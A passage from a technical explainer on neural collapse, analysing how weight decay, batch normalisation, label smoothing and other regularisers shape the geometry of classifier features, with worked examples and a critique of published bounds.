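The left-hand side is the probability that the classifier assigns to each wrong class. At the minimum, then, every wrong class gets probability exactly s. Solving for the gap gives the formula in Hong and Ling,

g = log(1/s − K + 1).

Since the logits of each example sum to zero, the correct one is (1 − 1/K)g and the others are −g/K. The features and the classifier rows both form simplex frames, with squared lengths

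‖w_k‖² = √(nλ_H/λ_W) (1 − 1/K) g

‖h_i‖² = √(λ_W/(nλ_H)) (1 − 1/K) g.

Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimiser is of this kind. Their proof also allows a bias, which is the same for every class at the minimum and so doesn't affect which class is predicted. The frame needs only K−1 dimensions, and the published version of their paper requires only d ≥ K−1 for this result.

As a worked example, take ten classes with 5,000 examples each, as in CIFAR-10, with λ_W = 0.0005 and λ_H = 0.000001. Then s is about 0.00158. The two losses give these solutions:

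| | Squared loss, no bias | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct logit | 0.98 | 5.79 |
| Each wrong logit | 0 | −0.64 |
| Gap | 0.98 | 6.44 |
| Squared length of a classifier row | 3.11 | 18.3 |
| Squared length of a feature vector | 0.311 | 1.83 |
| Cosine between raw class means | 0 | −1/9 |

Under cross-entropy, the correct class gets probability 0.986, so the loss is about 0.014. The classifier and feature penalties are about 0.046 each, and together they are more than six times that loss.

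Feature vectors are 0.316 times as long as classifier rows under both losses, because the ratio √(λ_W/(nλ_H)) doesn't depend on the loss.

Weakening the penalties makes the solution larger but does not change its angles. If both penalties were ten times weaker, s would be ten times smaller and the gap would rise only to about 8.8, and the class means would still form an exact simplex frame. The model's minimum has no intermediate degrees of collapse, because any positive penalty gives the full geometry unless it is too strong. If the degree of collapse in real networks varies with the decay, the shape of these minimisers cannot be the reason.

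### When the penalty is too strong

Both solutions shrink to zero when Ks reaches 1. For squared loss, the factor 1 − Ks becomes zero. For cross-entropy, s = 1/K gives every class the same probability, so the gap is zero. Beyond that point, the minimiser is W = 0 and H = 0. The network then gives the same output for every input, and the classes no longer have distinct means because all features are at the origin. Very strong decay can therefore prevent neural collapse even in a model built to produce it. In the worked example, Ks is only 0.016, and the product λ_Wλ_H would have to be 4,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

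Hong and Ling tested this threshold by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with penalties on the features and classifier instead of ordinary weight decay. Three classes had 500 examples each and seven had 100. For these class sizes, the model predicts that all logits vanish when √(λ_Wλ_H) reaches about 0.0102. The network's outputs became constant at a slightly lower value, between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

They also compared the average logits of trained networks with the model's solution. The relative error settled at about 0.04 in one VGG13 run and was about 0.1 in a VGG11 run with more unequal classes. These networks also had ordinary weight decay, but the agreement is good for a model that leaves out every layer below the features. The model can therefore describe real networks trained with a direct feature penalty, which ordinary training does not use.

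A ReLU also restricts the geometry. Its outputs cannot be negative, so the raw class means cannot have cosine −1/(K−1). *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) solves the model with this restriction and finds orthogonal class means under both losses. The squared-loss solution is otherwise unchanged, since orthogonal vectors can lie along the positive axes. Under cross-entropy, the threshold falls from Ks = 1 to Ks = √(1 − 1/K), or about 0.95 for ten classes, because part of each feature vector is now an average shared by all classes, which adds length without helping to separate them.

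### What the penalty removes

Under squared loss, the logits would collapse even without a penalty, because the only perfect fit is Z = Y, whose columns are identical within each class. But the features could still vary in two ways.

The features could contain the components mentioned earlier, which do not affect the logits. For example, if the classifier rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), two examples of the first class could have features (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −2), and both would get the correct logits (1, 0).

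The balance condition shows that the penalty removes all such components. Suppose a is a direction that the classifier ignores, so that Wa = 0. Then

λ_H ‖Hᵀa‖² = λ_H aᵀHHᵀa = λ_W aᵀWᵀWa = λ_W ‖Wa‖² = 0,

and no feature vector has any component along a. A ResNet18 has 512 feature dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the classifier ignores at least 502 independent directions. Squared loss alone puts no limit on the features in any of them.

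The penalty also removes distortions within the dimensions that the classifier does use. For example, with two dimensions and one example per class, classifier rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) again fit perfectly when the features are (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the raw class means are only 45 degrees apart. After centring, the means lie along the second axis while the first classifier row points diagonally, so NC3 fails. The squared entries of W and H add up to 6. Orthogonal features (1, 0) and (0, 1) with matching classifier rows fit just as well and reduce the sum to 4.

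Tirer and Bruna point out that the unpenalised squared loss has infinitely many minimisers with different structures, and that gradient descent from a random start typically ends at one that is not collapsed. They cite experiments by Mixon and colleagues in which the result depended on the initialisation. In this model, the penalty selects the collapsed solution from many that fit equally well. Cross-entropy without a penalty has no minimiser, so the outcome depends on the path training takes.

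### Why penalising only the classifier fails

Suppose the objective penalises W but puts no penalty or constraint on the features H. By the rescaling symmetry, dividing W by t and multiplying H by t leaves the logits unchanged but divides the penalty on W by t². In the worked example for cross-entropy, setting t = 10 would cut the classifier penalty from 0.046 to 0.00046. Since t can grow without limit, the penalty can be made as small as we like.

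The nuclear-norm formula leads to the same conclusion. When λ_H = 0, the factor √(λ_Wλ_H) is zero however large λ_W is, so the logits have no effective penalty. Under squared loss, the objective can approach zero but never reach it, because a perfect fit needs a non-zero W. Under cross-entropy, training can keep lowering the objective by growing the logits while shrinking the classifier. Penalising only the features fails in the same way, with the roles of the classifier and features reversed.

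In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why standard cross-entropy training with classifier decay often fails to reach the ideal geometry. They add that penalising weights, features and biases together solves the problem but leaves several penalty strengths to tune. They instead fix the lengths of features and classifier rows, so that only the angles can change.

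The penalty on the bias matters less for this argument, since the results of Tirer and Bruna and of Zhu and colleagues include cases without it where the minimisers still collapse. Enlarging the features adds no penalty only because the model has no layers below them. In a network with decay on every layer, larger features usually require larger weights elsewhere.

### Why training cannot get stuck in this model

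Training may not reach the global minimisers, so Zhu and colleagues examined every stationary point of the penalised cross-entropy, for classes of equal size and d greater than K. They proved that each one is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The loss therefore has no other local minima in which training could get stuck.

To see why, write G for the gradient of the average loss with respect to the logits, and σ₁ for its largest singular value. At a stationary point,

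GHᵀ = −λ_W W and WᵀG = −λ_H H.

If σ₁ is at most √(λ_Wλ_H), these equations imply that Z = WH satisfies the optimality condition of the convex problem. Any point that satisfies this condition minimises F, so (W, H) is a global minimum of f.

If σ₁ is larger, there is a way down. Since d is greater than K, some unit vector a satisfies Wa = 0. By the balance condition, no feature has a component along a either, so this feature dimension is completely unused. Let u and v be the unit vectors for which uᵀGv = σ₁, and make the small changes

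W → W + ε(λ_H/λ_W)^(1/4) uaᵀ

H → H − ε(λ_W/λ_H)^(1/4) avᵀ.

The classifier and the features start to use the idle dimension together. The first-order changes in the logits cancel because Wa and aᵀH are zero, which leaves a change of −ε²uvᵀ. To second order, this lowers the average loss by ε²σ₁ and raises the penalty by ε²√(λ_Wλ_H). The objective therefore changes by

−ε²(σ₁ − √(λ_Wλ_H)),

which is negative.

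The origin, W = 0 and H = 0, is the easiest stationary point to check. All classes have equal probability there, and σ₁ is 1/(K√n). This exceeds √(λ_Wλ_H) exactly when Ks is less than 1, the same threshold as before. In the worked example, moving from the origin into a new dimension lowers the loss by 63 times as much as it raises the penalty.

The proof needs an unused direction, which is guaranteed when d is greater than K. When d equals K, the classifier is a square matrix and might use every dimension. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the theorem still holds then, and Gu and Shen (2024) proved it in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d = K*. For each example, the gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the K logits sum to zero, so the matrix G of these gradients has rank at most K−1. Since W = −GHᵀ/λ_W at a stationary point, W also has rank at most K−1, which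 leaves an unused direction even when d equals K.

For squared loss, Gu and Shen compare the rank of W with that of the label matrix after subtracting the bias. If the ranks are equal, the stationary point is a global minimum. If W has lower rank, it has an unused direction, and training can lower the objective by using it to fit a missing part of the labels, unless the stationary point is a global minimum. Zhu and colleagues also found that ResNet18 on MNIST and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 still collapsed when the feature dimension was reduced to K.

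Zhu and colleagues conclude that gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches a collapsed solution in this model. They infer that collapse depends less on the algorithm than on the loss and the flexibility of the network. When they trained ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS (a method that also estimates curvature), using the same decay strength of 0.0005, the collapse metrics fell towards zero with all three. The much larger comparison by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, found that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a network collapses, so the theorem does not imply that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant in real training.

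The theorem also guarantees only where training ends, not how long it takes, so we can infer little from it about a run of 200 epochs. Convergence in the model can be extremely slow. Under gradient flow with a fixed classifier, a feature component that doesn't affect the classifier's output shrinks only through its own penalty, as e^(−λ_H t). With λ_H = 0.000001 and steps of size 0.1, it would take about 6.9 million steps to halve. Features in a real network move together through shared weights, so this number doesn't apply to them.

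### Practitioners penalise weights, not features

The main objection to the model is that ordinary weight decay has no ‖H‖² term. Zhu and colleagues reply that small weights and bounded inputs keep the features small, and they found similar collapse in ResNet18 with either kind of penalty. But an upper limit on feature size is weaker than the penalty in the proof. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on using collapse as a training target, notes that the theorem links an objective to its best geometry but leaves out how a finite network learns its features.

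Averaging within a class is the first step of the argument to fail in a real network. In the model, swapping the feature vectors of two examples from the same class leaves the penalised loss unchanged. But a network's weights have to produce each feature vector from a particular input, and some inputs require a larger weight penalty than others.

A single linear layer shows how weight decay can differ from a direct penalty on features. Suppose a class has two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the layer computes one feature with weights (a, b). The feature values are then a and 2b. Values of 1 and 2 require weights (1, 1), with squared norm 2. If both values equal their average, 1.5, the weights are (1.5, 0.75) and the squared norm rises to 2.81. A direct penalty on the squared features is instead lower for the equal values, at 4.5 compared with 5 for the unequal ones. Weight decay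 can therefore favour features that differ within a class, because a larger input needs a smaller weight to produce the same feature value.

The example shows that replacing weight decay with a feature penalty can reverse which solution has the smaller penalty. The loss still pushes the two inputs towards the same logits, though, so the example does not show that real networks fail to collapse. A proof for a full network must account for this dependence on the inputs. With several trained layers, the effective penalty on the logits is also no longer the nuclear norm.

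## What batch normalisation and other regularisers contribute

Ordinary weight decay has no term for the size of the features, but a batch normalisation layer directly before the classifier can supply one. For each feature coordinate j, the layer subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a trainable scale γ_j. (Most versions also add a trainable offset, which Pan and Cao leave out.) The coordinate then has mean zero and mean square γ_j². Summing over coordinates gives

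(1/N) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² = ‖γ‖²,

so the average squared feature length depends only on γ. If weight decay of strength λ acts on γ as well as on W, the penalty on γ is

(λ/2)‖γ‖² = (λ/2N)‖H‖².

This is exactly the feature penalty of the unconstrained features model, with λ_H = λ/N.

The cross-entropy solution of that model therefore carries over, since its features average to zero and the layer can produce them. With λ_W = λ, s = √(nλ_Wλ_H) becomes λ/√K, which is the probability that each wrong class gets at the minimum. The solution shrinks to zero at λ = 1/√K, which is also the limit on λ in Pan and Cao's theorem. For ten classes, λ = 0.005 gives s = 0.00158, the same value as in the earlier worked example. These results are exact when the layer normalises over the whole training set. Small batches rarely contain every class equally often, so an image's features shift slightly from batch to batch.

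Normalisation also weakens the objection that some inputs need larger weights than others. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by a positive number doesn't change the layer's output. If every hidden layer has batch normalisation, we can shrink all the earlier weights, and so their penalty, without changing the features. The penalty conflicts with fit only for W and the last γ. Pan and Cao penalise only these two in their theorem and list this as a limitation, but for such a network the restriction hardly affects the lowest achievable loss. During training, decay on the earlier layers matters mainly because it changes the effective learning rate.

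Many standard networks do not quite fit this description. In ResNet18, for example, a skip connection, a ReLU and an averaging step come between the last normalisation layer and the classifier, so γ influences the feature size but does not fully determine it.

In *Dynamics and Neural Collapse in Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss*, Rangamani, Xu and colleagues (2021) likewise expect training with squared loss to reach minimum-norm solutions when it combines weight decay with normalisation.

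### Pan and Cao's bounds

Real training stops short of the exact minimum, and Pan and Cao ask how close to collapse a network must be when its loss is nearly optimal. They measure collapse with cosines between centred features. The within-class cosine is the average over all pairs of examples in a class, and it equals 1 under NC1. The between-class cosine is the average over pairs with one example from each of two classes, and it equals −1/(K−1) under NC2. Cosines don't depend on length, so features (1, 0) and (3, 0) in the same class count as perfectly collapsed.

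Their first theorem assumes limits on size and doesn't mention weight decay. Suppose the root-mean-square feature length is at most α and ‖W‖ is at most √K β. The lowest possible cross-entropy is then

m = log( 1 + (K−1) exp(−Kαβ/(K−1)) ),

which a simplex frame achieves. If the network's loss is at most m + ε, then for all but a fraction δ of the classes

within-class cosine ≥ 1 − O( (e^(O(Kαβ))/αβ) √(ε/δ) ),

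and for all but a fraction δ of the pairs of classes

between-class cosine ≤ −1/(K−1) + O( (e^(O(Kαβ))/αβ) (ε/δ)^(1/6) ).

O(·) omits constant factors. A similar bound applies to the angle between a class mean and its classifier row, which is the directional part of NC3.

Like the argument for exact minimisers, the proof averages logits. When the loss is within ε of the minimum, averaging can lower it by at most ε. The more strongly the loss curves, the less the individual logits can differ from their average. If the second derivative of a function is at least c, any subset containing a fraction δ of the values has a mean within √(2ε(1−δ)/(cδ)) of the overall mean. Cross-entropy is nearly flat for very confident predictions, so large features and weights make c small and the bound loose.

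The second theorem adds batch normalisation and weight decay. Decay on W and γ keeps αβ below roughly log(K/λ), which turns the exponential factor into a power:

within-class cosine ≥ 1 − O( (K/λ)^(O(K)) √(ε/δ) )

between-class cosine ≤ −1/(K−1) + O( (K/λ)^(O(K)) (ε/δ)^(1/6) ).

Both bounds tighten as λ grows, because stronger decay keeps the logits smaller and the loss more curved. With ten classes, the correct class has probability 0.9986 at the minimum for λ = 0.0005 and 0.986 for λ = 0.005. The loss is about ten times more curved at the larger λ.

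### How informative the bounds are

The factor (K/λ)^(O(K)) is enormous even for small problems. It arises because the proof uses the smallest curvature over all logit values that the size limits allow, not the curvature near the minimum. For ten classes and λ = 0.005, the logits can range from about −64 to 64. The smallest curvature in that range is about 10⁻²⁹, compared with 0.014 at the minimum.

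With the constants from the proof, we can calculate how small the loss gap ε must be before the within-class bound rises above zero, a value that every network satisfies anyway. With δ = 1/K, which allows one class to be an exception, the results are:

| Decay λ | 4 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |

All four gaps are smaller than the 32-bit rounding error of the loss. The theorem proves that collapse must follow if the loss gets close enough to its minimum, but it does not guarantee collapse in any feasible training run.

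The true dependence on λ may be much weaker. Suppose that, at the minimum, each feature vector gains a component that doesn't affect the classifier's output, and that these components average to zero within each class. If their average squared length is v², the cross-entropy stays the same and the penalty rises by λv²/2. A loss gap of ε therefore allows v² = 2ε/λ. For ten classes and a gap of 0.001, this lowers the within-class cosine to 0.86 at λ = 0.0005, to 0.98 at λ = 0.005 and to 0.997 at λ = 0.05. Other deviations could lower the cosine further, so these numbers can't replace the bound.

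They do suggest why stronger decay might go with stronger collapse in practice. If two networks are equally far above their respective minimum losses, the one with stronger decay can vary less in this way, even though both minima are fully collapsed.

### Experiments with and without batch normalisation

Pan and Cao tested the predicted trend by recording the lowest within-class cosine of any class and the highest between-class cosine of any pair of classes, so one poorly collapsed class is enough to give a network a bad score.

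They first trained fully connected ReLU networks with three and six layers on 8,000 synthetic points, divided into four classes by random planes through the origin. They tried 15 decay values from 0.0001 to 0.1, with five random seeds for each. With batch normalisation, collapse became much stronger as decay increased. Without it, the six-layer network could no longer fit the training data once decay reached 0.003, while the normalised network fitted the data at every decay value.

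The image experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 11 weight decay values from 0.0001 to 0.03 and three seeds. VGG11 with batch normalisation and ResNet18 both collapsed more as decay increased, but VGG11 without batch normalisation did not. Further runs with VGG11 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 mostly gave the same results. The paper shows the cosines only as curves, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

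In some normalised networks, however, the between-class cosine began to rise at high weight decay, when the within-class cosine was already close to 1. Pan and Cao attribute this to underfitting. On ImageNet32, which has 1,000 classes, ResNet followed the prediction, but in VGG11 and VGG19 with batch normalisation both cosines rose with decay, meaning that examples of different classes also became more alike. To explain this, Pan and Cao argue that optimisation matters more than their bound when there are many classes. This is plausible, since the bound is already uninformative with ten classes.

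The comparison also has two weaknesses. In the normalised VGG networks, Pan and Cao replaced dropout (randomly setting features to zero during training) with more batch normalisation, so the two versions differ in dropout as well as batch normalisation. The synthetic experiments used a step size of only 0.001 and ran for about 12,600 steps (200 epochs at batch size 128). Over that many steps, a weight decay of 0.001 shrinks a weight by at most 1.3% in plain gradient descent, or about 12% with momentum of 0.9. The runs with weak decay probably ended far from the penalised minimum, so they test the trend with λ but not the theorem.

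The evidence on feature size is less settled. The theory gives stronger guarantees when features are smaller, and a 2024 version of Pan and Cao's paper listed a lower feature norm among the conditions associated with stronger collapse. The abstract of the 2026 journal version no longer lists this condition.

### Fixing lengths instead of penalising them

*Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) controls size more directly, by fixing every feature vector at length 1 and every classifier row at length τ, then minimising cross-entropy over the directions alone. According to Koromilas and colleagues' summary, every minimum is fully collapsed, so training has no uncollapsed local minimum to get stuck in.

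The optimal angles are the same as with penalties, and τ replaces the penalty strengths. At the minimum the correct logit equals τ, so τ = 5.79 reproduces the logits of the worked example for cross-entropy. A penalty that is too strong makes the solution vanish, but no positive τ does. Under the constraint, removing components that the classifier ignores also lowers the loss itself, because it leaves more of the fixed length for the correct logit.

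Batch normalisation controls only the average squared length of the features over a batch, so individual features can still be longer or shorter. Even so, if its scale parameter γ is fixed at 1, the features cannot grow to compensate for a shrinking classifier, and a penalty on the classifier weights W alone is enough to limit the logits. In the simplified model, collapse therefore requires some limit on the size of both the features and the classifier, and weight decay is only one way to impose it.

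Fixed lengths may also speed up collapse. On four benchmarks including ImageNet-1K, Koromilas and colleagues trained networks with two losses that normalise both features and classifier rows. These networks matched the final collapse of ordinary cross-entropy training on four of five metrics in under 7.5% of the iterations. The speed-up cannot be attributed to normalisation alone, because each loss also differs from cross-entropy in another way. One compares each class's classifier row with all the examples in a batch, instead of comparing each example with all the classes. The other removes the correct match from the denominator of the softmax.

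### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with 1 − r + r/K for the correct class and r/K for each of the others, where r is the smoothing amount and K is the number of classes. For ten classes and r = 0.05, the targets are 0.955 and 0.005.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solved the unconstrained features model for this loss. The optimal geometry is the same simplex frame, but the features and classifier are smaller. Smoothing and the L2 penalties enter the solution as a sum, so that each wrong class gets probability s + r/K and the logit gap is

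g = log( 1/(s + r/K) − K + 1 ).

In the worked example, setting r = 0.05 reduces the gap from 6.44 to 4.96 and shrinks every squared length by 23%. The solution now vanishes when Ks + r reaches 1.

Smoothing can replace only part of the penalty's effect. When s is zero, the formula still gives a finite gap of 5.25, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would keep pushing the logits apart. But as with unpenalised squared loss, the features can keep any component that the classifier ignores, so NC1 need not hold.

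Label smoothing also directly penalises differences among the probabilities of the wrong classes. Suppose a three-class model gives the correct class probability 0.9. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.105 however the remaining 0.1 is divided. With smoothing at r = 0.05, the loss is 0.202 if the wrong classes get 0.05 each and 0.219 if they get 0.09 and 0.01. Under collapse all wrong logits are equal, so smoothing favours NC2 even before the penalty has much effect.

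Guo and colleagues compared training with and without label smoothing over 800 epochs. They used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, with no data augmentation. With a smoothing amount of r = 0.05, NC1 and NC2 fell faster and ended lower than without smoothing, while NC3 was similarly low in both cases. At equal NC1, the smoothed networks had lower NC2. Collapse was weaker at very small and very large values of r, but results were stable between 0.02 and 0.8.

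They offer a partial explanation for the faster approach to collapse. Gradient descent converges slowly when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others, and they proved that label smoothing reduces the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest at the minimum. The proof holds either the features or the classifier fixed, so it doesn't cover both changing together. The comparison used a weight decay of 0.0005 on all three datasets, so it is good evidence that smoothing speeds up collapse when weight decay is present, but it doesn't test whether smoothing can replace weight decay.

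### Data augmentation and dropout

Augmenting images with crops and flips doesn't change their labels. In the unconstrained features model, this only adds examples to each class, so the optimal angles don't change. A real network has to map more varied inputs to the same point, which could slow its approach to collapse. Neither Papyan and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues used augmentation, so their experiments don't show whether it has this effect.

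Mixup changes the geometry. It blends two training images with weights t and 1 − t, and their labels in the same proportions. With ten equally sized classes, about 90% of random pairs combine different classes, so most training examples no longer belong to a single class and NC1 does not apply to them.

Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*, trained a WideResNet and a vision transformer with mixup on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The classifier still moved towards a simplex frame, and blends of two images from the same class had features close to that class's classifier row. Features of blends from different classes lay in channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends near the middle. Under squared loss, the features of these mixed-class blends were weighted averages of the class features.

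Fisher and colleagues also derived the best features in a penalised free-feature model, assuming that the classifier forms a simplex frame. Same-class blends then align with the classifier for every value of t, and each different-class blend is a combination of two classifier rows. The predicted channels form a hexagon, which differs from the pattern on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They based the assumption about the classifier on their measurements and did not prove it, so the theory does not explain why the classifier still forms a simplex frame under mixup.

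These networks used no dropout, but a short calculation shows how dropout differs from weight decay. Suppose dropout sets each feature coordinate to zero with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. Under squared loss, this adds on average

(p/(1−p)) Σ_j h_j² ‖W_j‖²

to the loss of an example, where W_j is column j of the classifier. Making the features ten times larger and the classifier ten times smaller leaves this term unchanged. Dropout on the features can therefore discourage large logits, but it cannot determine how features and classifier share their size.

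## What has been proved for networks trained end to end

When all layers of a network train together from the raw inputs, the effective penalty on a set of features is their representation cost: the smallest sum of squared weights with which the lower layers can turn the training inputs into those features. Suppose a single linear layer does this work, so that H = W₁X, and the inputs are linearly independent. The cheapest weights are then W₁ = HX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, and they cost

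‖W₁‖² = Tr( H (XᵀX)⁻¹ Hᵀ ).

If the inputs are orthogonal and equally long, this is proportional to ‖H‖², the penalty in the unconstrained features model. Otherwise it depends on which inputs resemble each other. For two inputs of length 1 with cosine 0.9, it is 1.05 if both have the feature value 1, but 20 if their values are 1 and −1, although ‖H‖² is 2 in both cases. If the cosine were −0.9, it would be 20 for equal values and 1.05 for opposite ones.

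The weight decay penalty also depends on the architecture. Multiplying every feature by t multiplies the penalty by t² when one linear layer produces the features, but only by t^(2/m) when m linear layers do. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, note that because of this mismatch, the best solutions of the simplified model may not be the best for a real network.

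There are two main ways around the problem. Jacot and colleagues avoid computing the representation cost by starting from properties that we can check in a trained network, a good fit and balanced final layers. Súkeník and colleagues instead show that the cost almost vanishes in very deep residual networks.

### From fit and balance to NC1

Jacot and colleagues study networks whose non-linear layers are followed by at least two linear ones, trained with squared loss. Let W be the classifier, V the linear layer below it and Z the input to V, so that H = VZ. Their theorem has three conditions:

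- The network nearly fits the labels: ‖WH − Y‖ ≤ ε₁.
- The linear layers are nearly balanced: the largest singular value of WᵀW − VVᵀ is at most ε₂.
- No singular value of W, V, H or Z exceeds r.

The proof splits each feature vector into a part that the classifier reads and a part that it ignores. Let P = W⁺W, the projection onto the directions that the classifier reads. Then

H = PH + (I − P)H.

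The part that the classifier reads can be written as

PH = W⁺Y + W⁺(WH − Y).

Two examples of the same class have the same column in Y, so W⁺Y is perfectly collapsed. The other term is the fitting error, mapped back from the logits to the features. Its norm is at most ε₁/s, where s is the smallest singular value of W. This s cannot be very small, because W has to map features of limited size close to the labels. When the classes are the same size, every singular value of Y is √n, which gives sr ≥ √n − ε₁. The fitting error in the features is therefore at most ε₁r/(√n − ε₁).

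That leaves the part the classifier ignores, which a good fit does not restrict at all. Here the proof uses H = VZ:

‖(I − P)VZ‖² ≤ r² Tr( (I − P)VVᵀ )

= r² Tr( (I − P)(VVᵀ − WᵀW) )

≤ r² d ε₂.

Because W(I − P) = 0, subtracting WᵀW in the middle line changes nothing. If V had a large component in a direction that W maps to zero, the two layers would be unbalanced in that direction.

Adding the two errors gives

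‖H − W⁺Y‖ ≤ r( ε₁/(√n − ε₁) + √(dε₂) ).

The features are thus close to a collapsed matrix. Their class means also stay apart, because the classifier stretches distances by at most r and must map the means to nearly one-hot labels. Together these facts imply that NC1 = O((ε₁ + √ε₂)²).

In the earlier example of balanced layers without collapse, inputs from the same class had different logits. A near-perfect fit under squared loss rules out such differences. The argument doesn't carry over directly to cross-entropy, which has no finite target for the logits.

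Weight decay appears nowhere in these conditions. Layers that start balanced and stay balanced would satisfy them just as well.

But the required balance is strict. For an exact fit, r⁴ must be at least n, and the explicit bound on NC1 in the preprint by Jacot and colleagues is then at least dε₂/(K − 1). With 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, guaranteeing an NC1 of 0.01 requires ε₂ below 0.00018. With 5,000 examples per class and the smallest possible r, the non-zero eigenvalues of WᵀW are about 71, so the layers would have to match to within a few parts per million.

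The proof also fails if a ReLU follows V. Suppose V sends every input to a multiple of (1, −1), and the classifier's output depends only on the features' component in that direction. Without a ReLU, the features have no other component. A ReLU changes (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1), which gives both a component along (1, 1) that does not affect the output.

### What NC2 and NC3 need in addition

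Fit and balance do not determine the angles between classes. H is close to W⁺Y, so the class means are close to the columns of W⁺, which are orthogonal and equally long only if all K singular values of W are equal. Jacot and colleagues therefore study the condition number κ(W), the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value. They measure NC2 by the condition number of the matrix of class means, which is 1 for orthogonal means of equal length. Their NC3 metric is the average cosine between a feature vector and the classifier row of its class.

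A deeper linear head brings κ(W) closer to 1. For two balanced layers,

(WV)(WV)ᵀ = W(VVᵀ)Wᵀ = W(WᵀW)Wᵀ = (WWᵀ)².

In the same way, if the head has L₂ balanced linear layers with product M, then MMᵀ = (WWᵀ)^(L₂), and so

κ(W) = κ(M)^(1/L₂).

If κ(M) is 100, then κ(W) is 10 with two linear layers, 2.5 with five and 1.26 with twenty. κ(W) also limits how far the class means can be out of alignment with the classifier rows. When fit and balance are exact, the mean of class k is column k of W⁺. Its inner product with classifier row k is 1, and the cosine between them is at least 1/κ(W), which is 0.79 with twenty layers.

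This works only if κ(M) stays bounded as the head gets deeper. Jacot and colleagues prove that it does at every global minimum of the penalised loss, provided that λ is small and the non-linear layers can output the labels themselves. Let c be the sum of squared weights that those layers need to do so. If the linear layers then pass the labels on unchanged, the squared weights of the whole network sum to KL₂ + c. A global minimiser cannot have a larger sum than this, and a badly conditioned head would require one. The resulting bound on κ(M) does not depend on L₂, so global minimisers approach full collapse as the head gets deeper.

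The bound is loose, though. If c is about L₁K, where L₁ is the number of non-linear layers, and the largest singular value of X is about √n, it reduces to

κ(W) ≤ exp( L₁K log K / (2L₂) ).

For ten classes and three non-linear layers, this falls below 2 only with about 50 linear layers.

Large step sizes can also lead to good conditioning. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable where the sharpest curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, and in practice training often stays near that limit. Jacot and colleagues show that badly conditioned linear layers raise the curvature of a network that nearly fits its data. A step size of order 1/L₂ should therefore lead training towards networks with at least some well-conditioned products of linear layers.

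### What gradient descent provably reaches

A separate theorem shows that gradient descent with weight decay meets the conditions for NC1. It assumes the following:

- The first hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, which means 50,000 for CIFAR-10. From the second layer on, widths never increase.
- The activation function is smooth, and its slope always lies between some positive γ and 1. A smoothed leaky ReLU qualifies, but an ordinary ReLU does not, because its slope is zero for negative inputs.
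- The initial weights satisfy an inequality on their singular values. A small second layer with large weights elsewhere is enough. So is LeCun's standard random initialisation, if the first layer's width is at least a suitable multiple of N.
- The network ends in at least two linear layers.
- Training uses the full dataset at every step, squared loss and an L2 penalty on all weights. The decay strength λ is of order ε₁² and the step size is of order ε₂.

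The proof divides training into two phases. In the fitting phase, which takes time of order log(1/λ), the penalised loss falls exponentially to at most ε₁². The steps are small enough that the loss never rises afterwards, which preserves the fit and keeps the weights bounded, since (λ/2)‖θ‖² can't exceed ε₁² either.

The balancing phase takes time of order log(1/ε₂)/λ, during which weight decay shrinks the imbalance between the linear layers exponentially. In the proof, the network first fits its labels, and weight decay then slowly removes the variation left after fitting. This order resembles the terminal phase of training.

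The theorem requires step sizes far smaller than those used in practice. For a network with three non-linear and two linear layers and only 100 training examples, LeCun's initialisation gives the first layer a squared norm of about 100. If the inputs have length 1, the explicit conditions in the preprint by Jacot and colleagues then require a step size below 10⁻²⁸ε₂. The theorem establishes that training with weight decay can lead to collapse, but it gives little information about any run that someone could carry out.

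It also does not extend to NC2 and NC3. The large-step argument requires step sizes of order 1/L₂, whereas the proof of NC1 requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with depth. Jacot and colleagues attribute these tiny steps to the balancing phase, where they have little control over gradient descent unless it stays close to gradient flow. They hope a more careful analysis will close the gap between the two step sizes.

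Their experiments suggest that the mechanism operates under much milder conditions. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and a ResNet20 with extra layers on CIFAR-10, using squared loss and a step size of 0.001. The CIFAR-10 example had six extra layers, the last three of them linear, and was trained for 5,000 epochs. NC2 improved from one linear layer to the next. They also varied the number of linear layers from one to five on MNIST and from one to six on CIFAR-10. Adding linear layers clearly improved NC2 in the last layer but hardly changed NC1.

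The imbalance between linear layers fell exponentially and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to the large step size. When the step size dropped tenfold after 80% of training, the imbalance started to fall again, more slowly. The imbalance between non-linear layers levelled off at a much higher value. As the number of non-linear layers was increased from 4 to 12, they became more balanced and used their ReLUs less.

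All these runs used weight decay, and the comparisons of head depth averaged over different decay strengths. The runs support the predictions about depth and balance, but don't test whether decay causes the collapse. They also show that NC1 can occur without a head with two linear layers, which Jacot and colleagues name as an open problem for the theory.

### Why deep residual networks make features cheap

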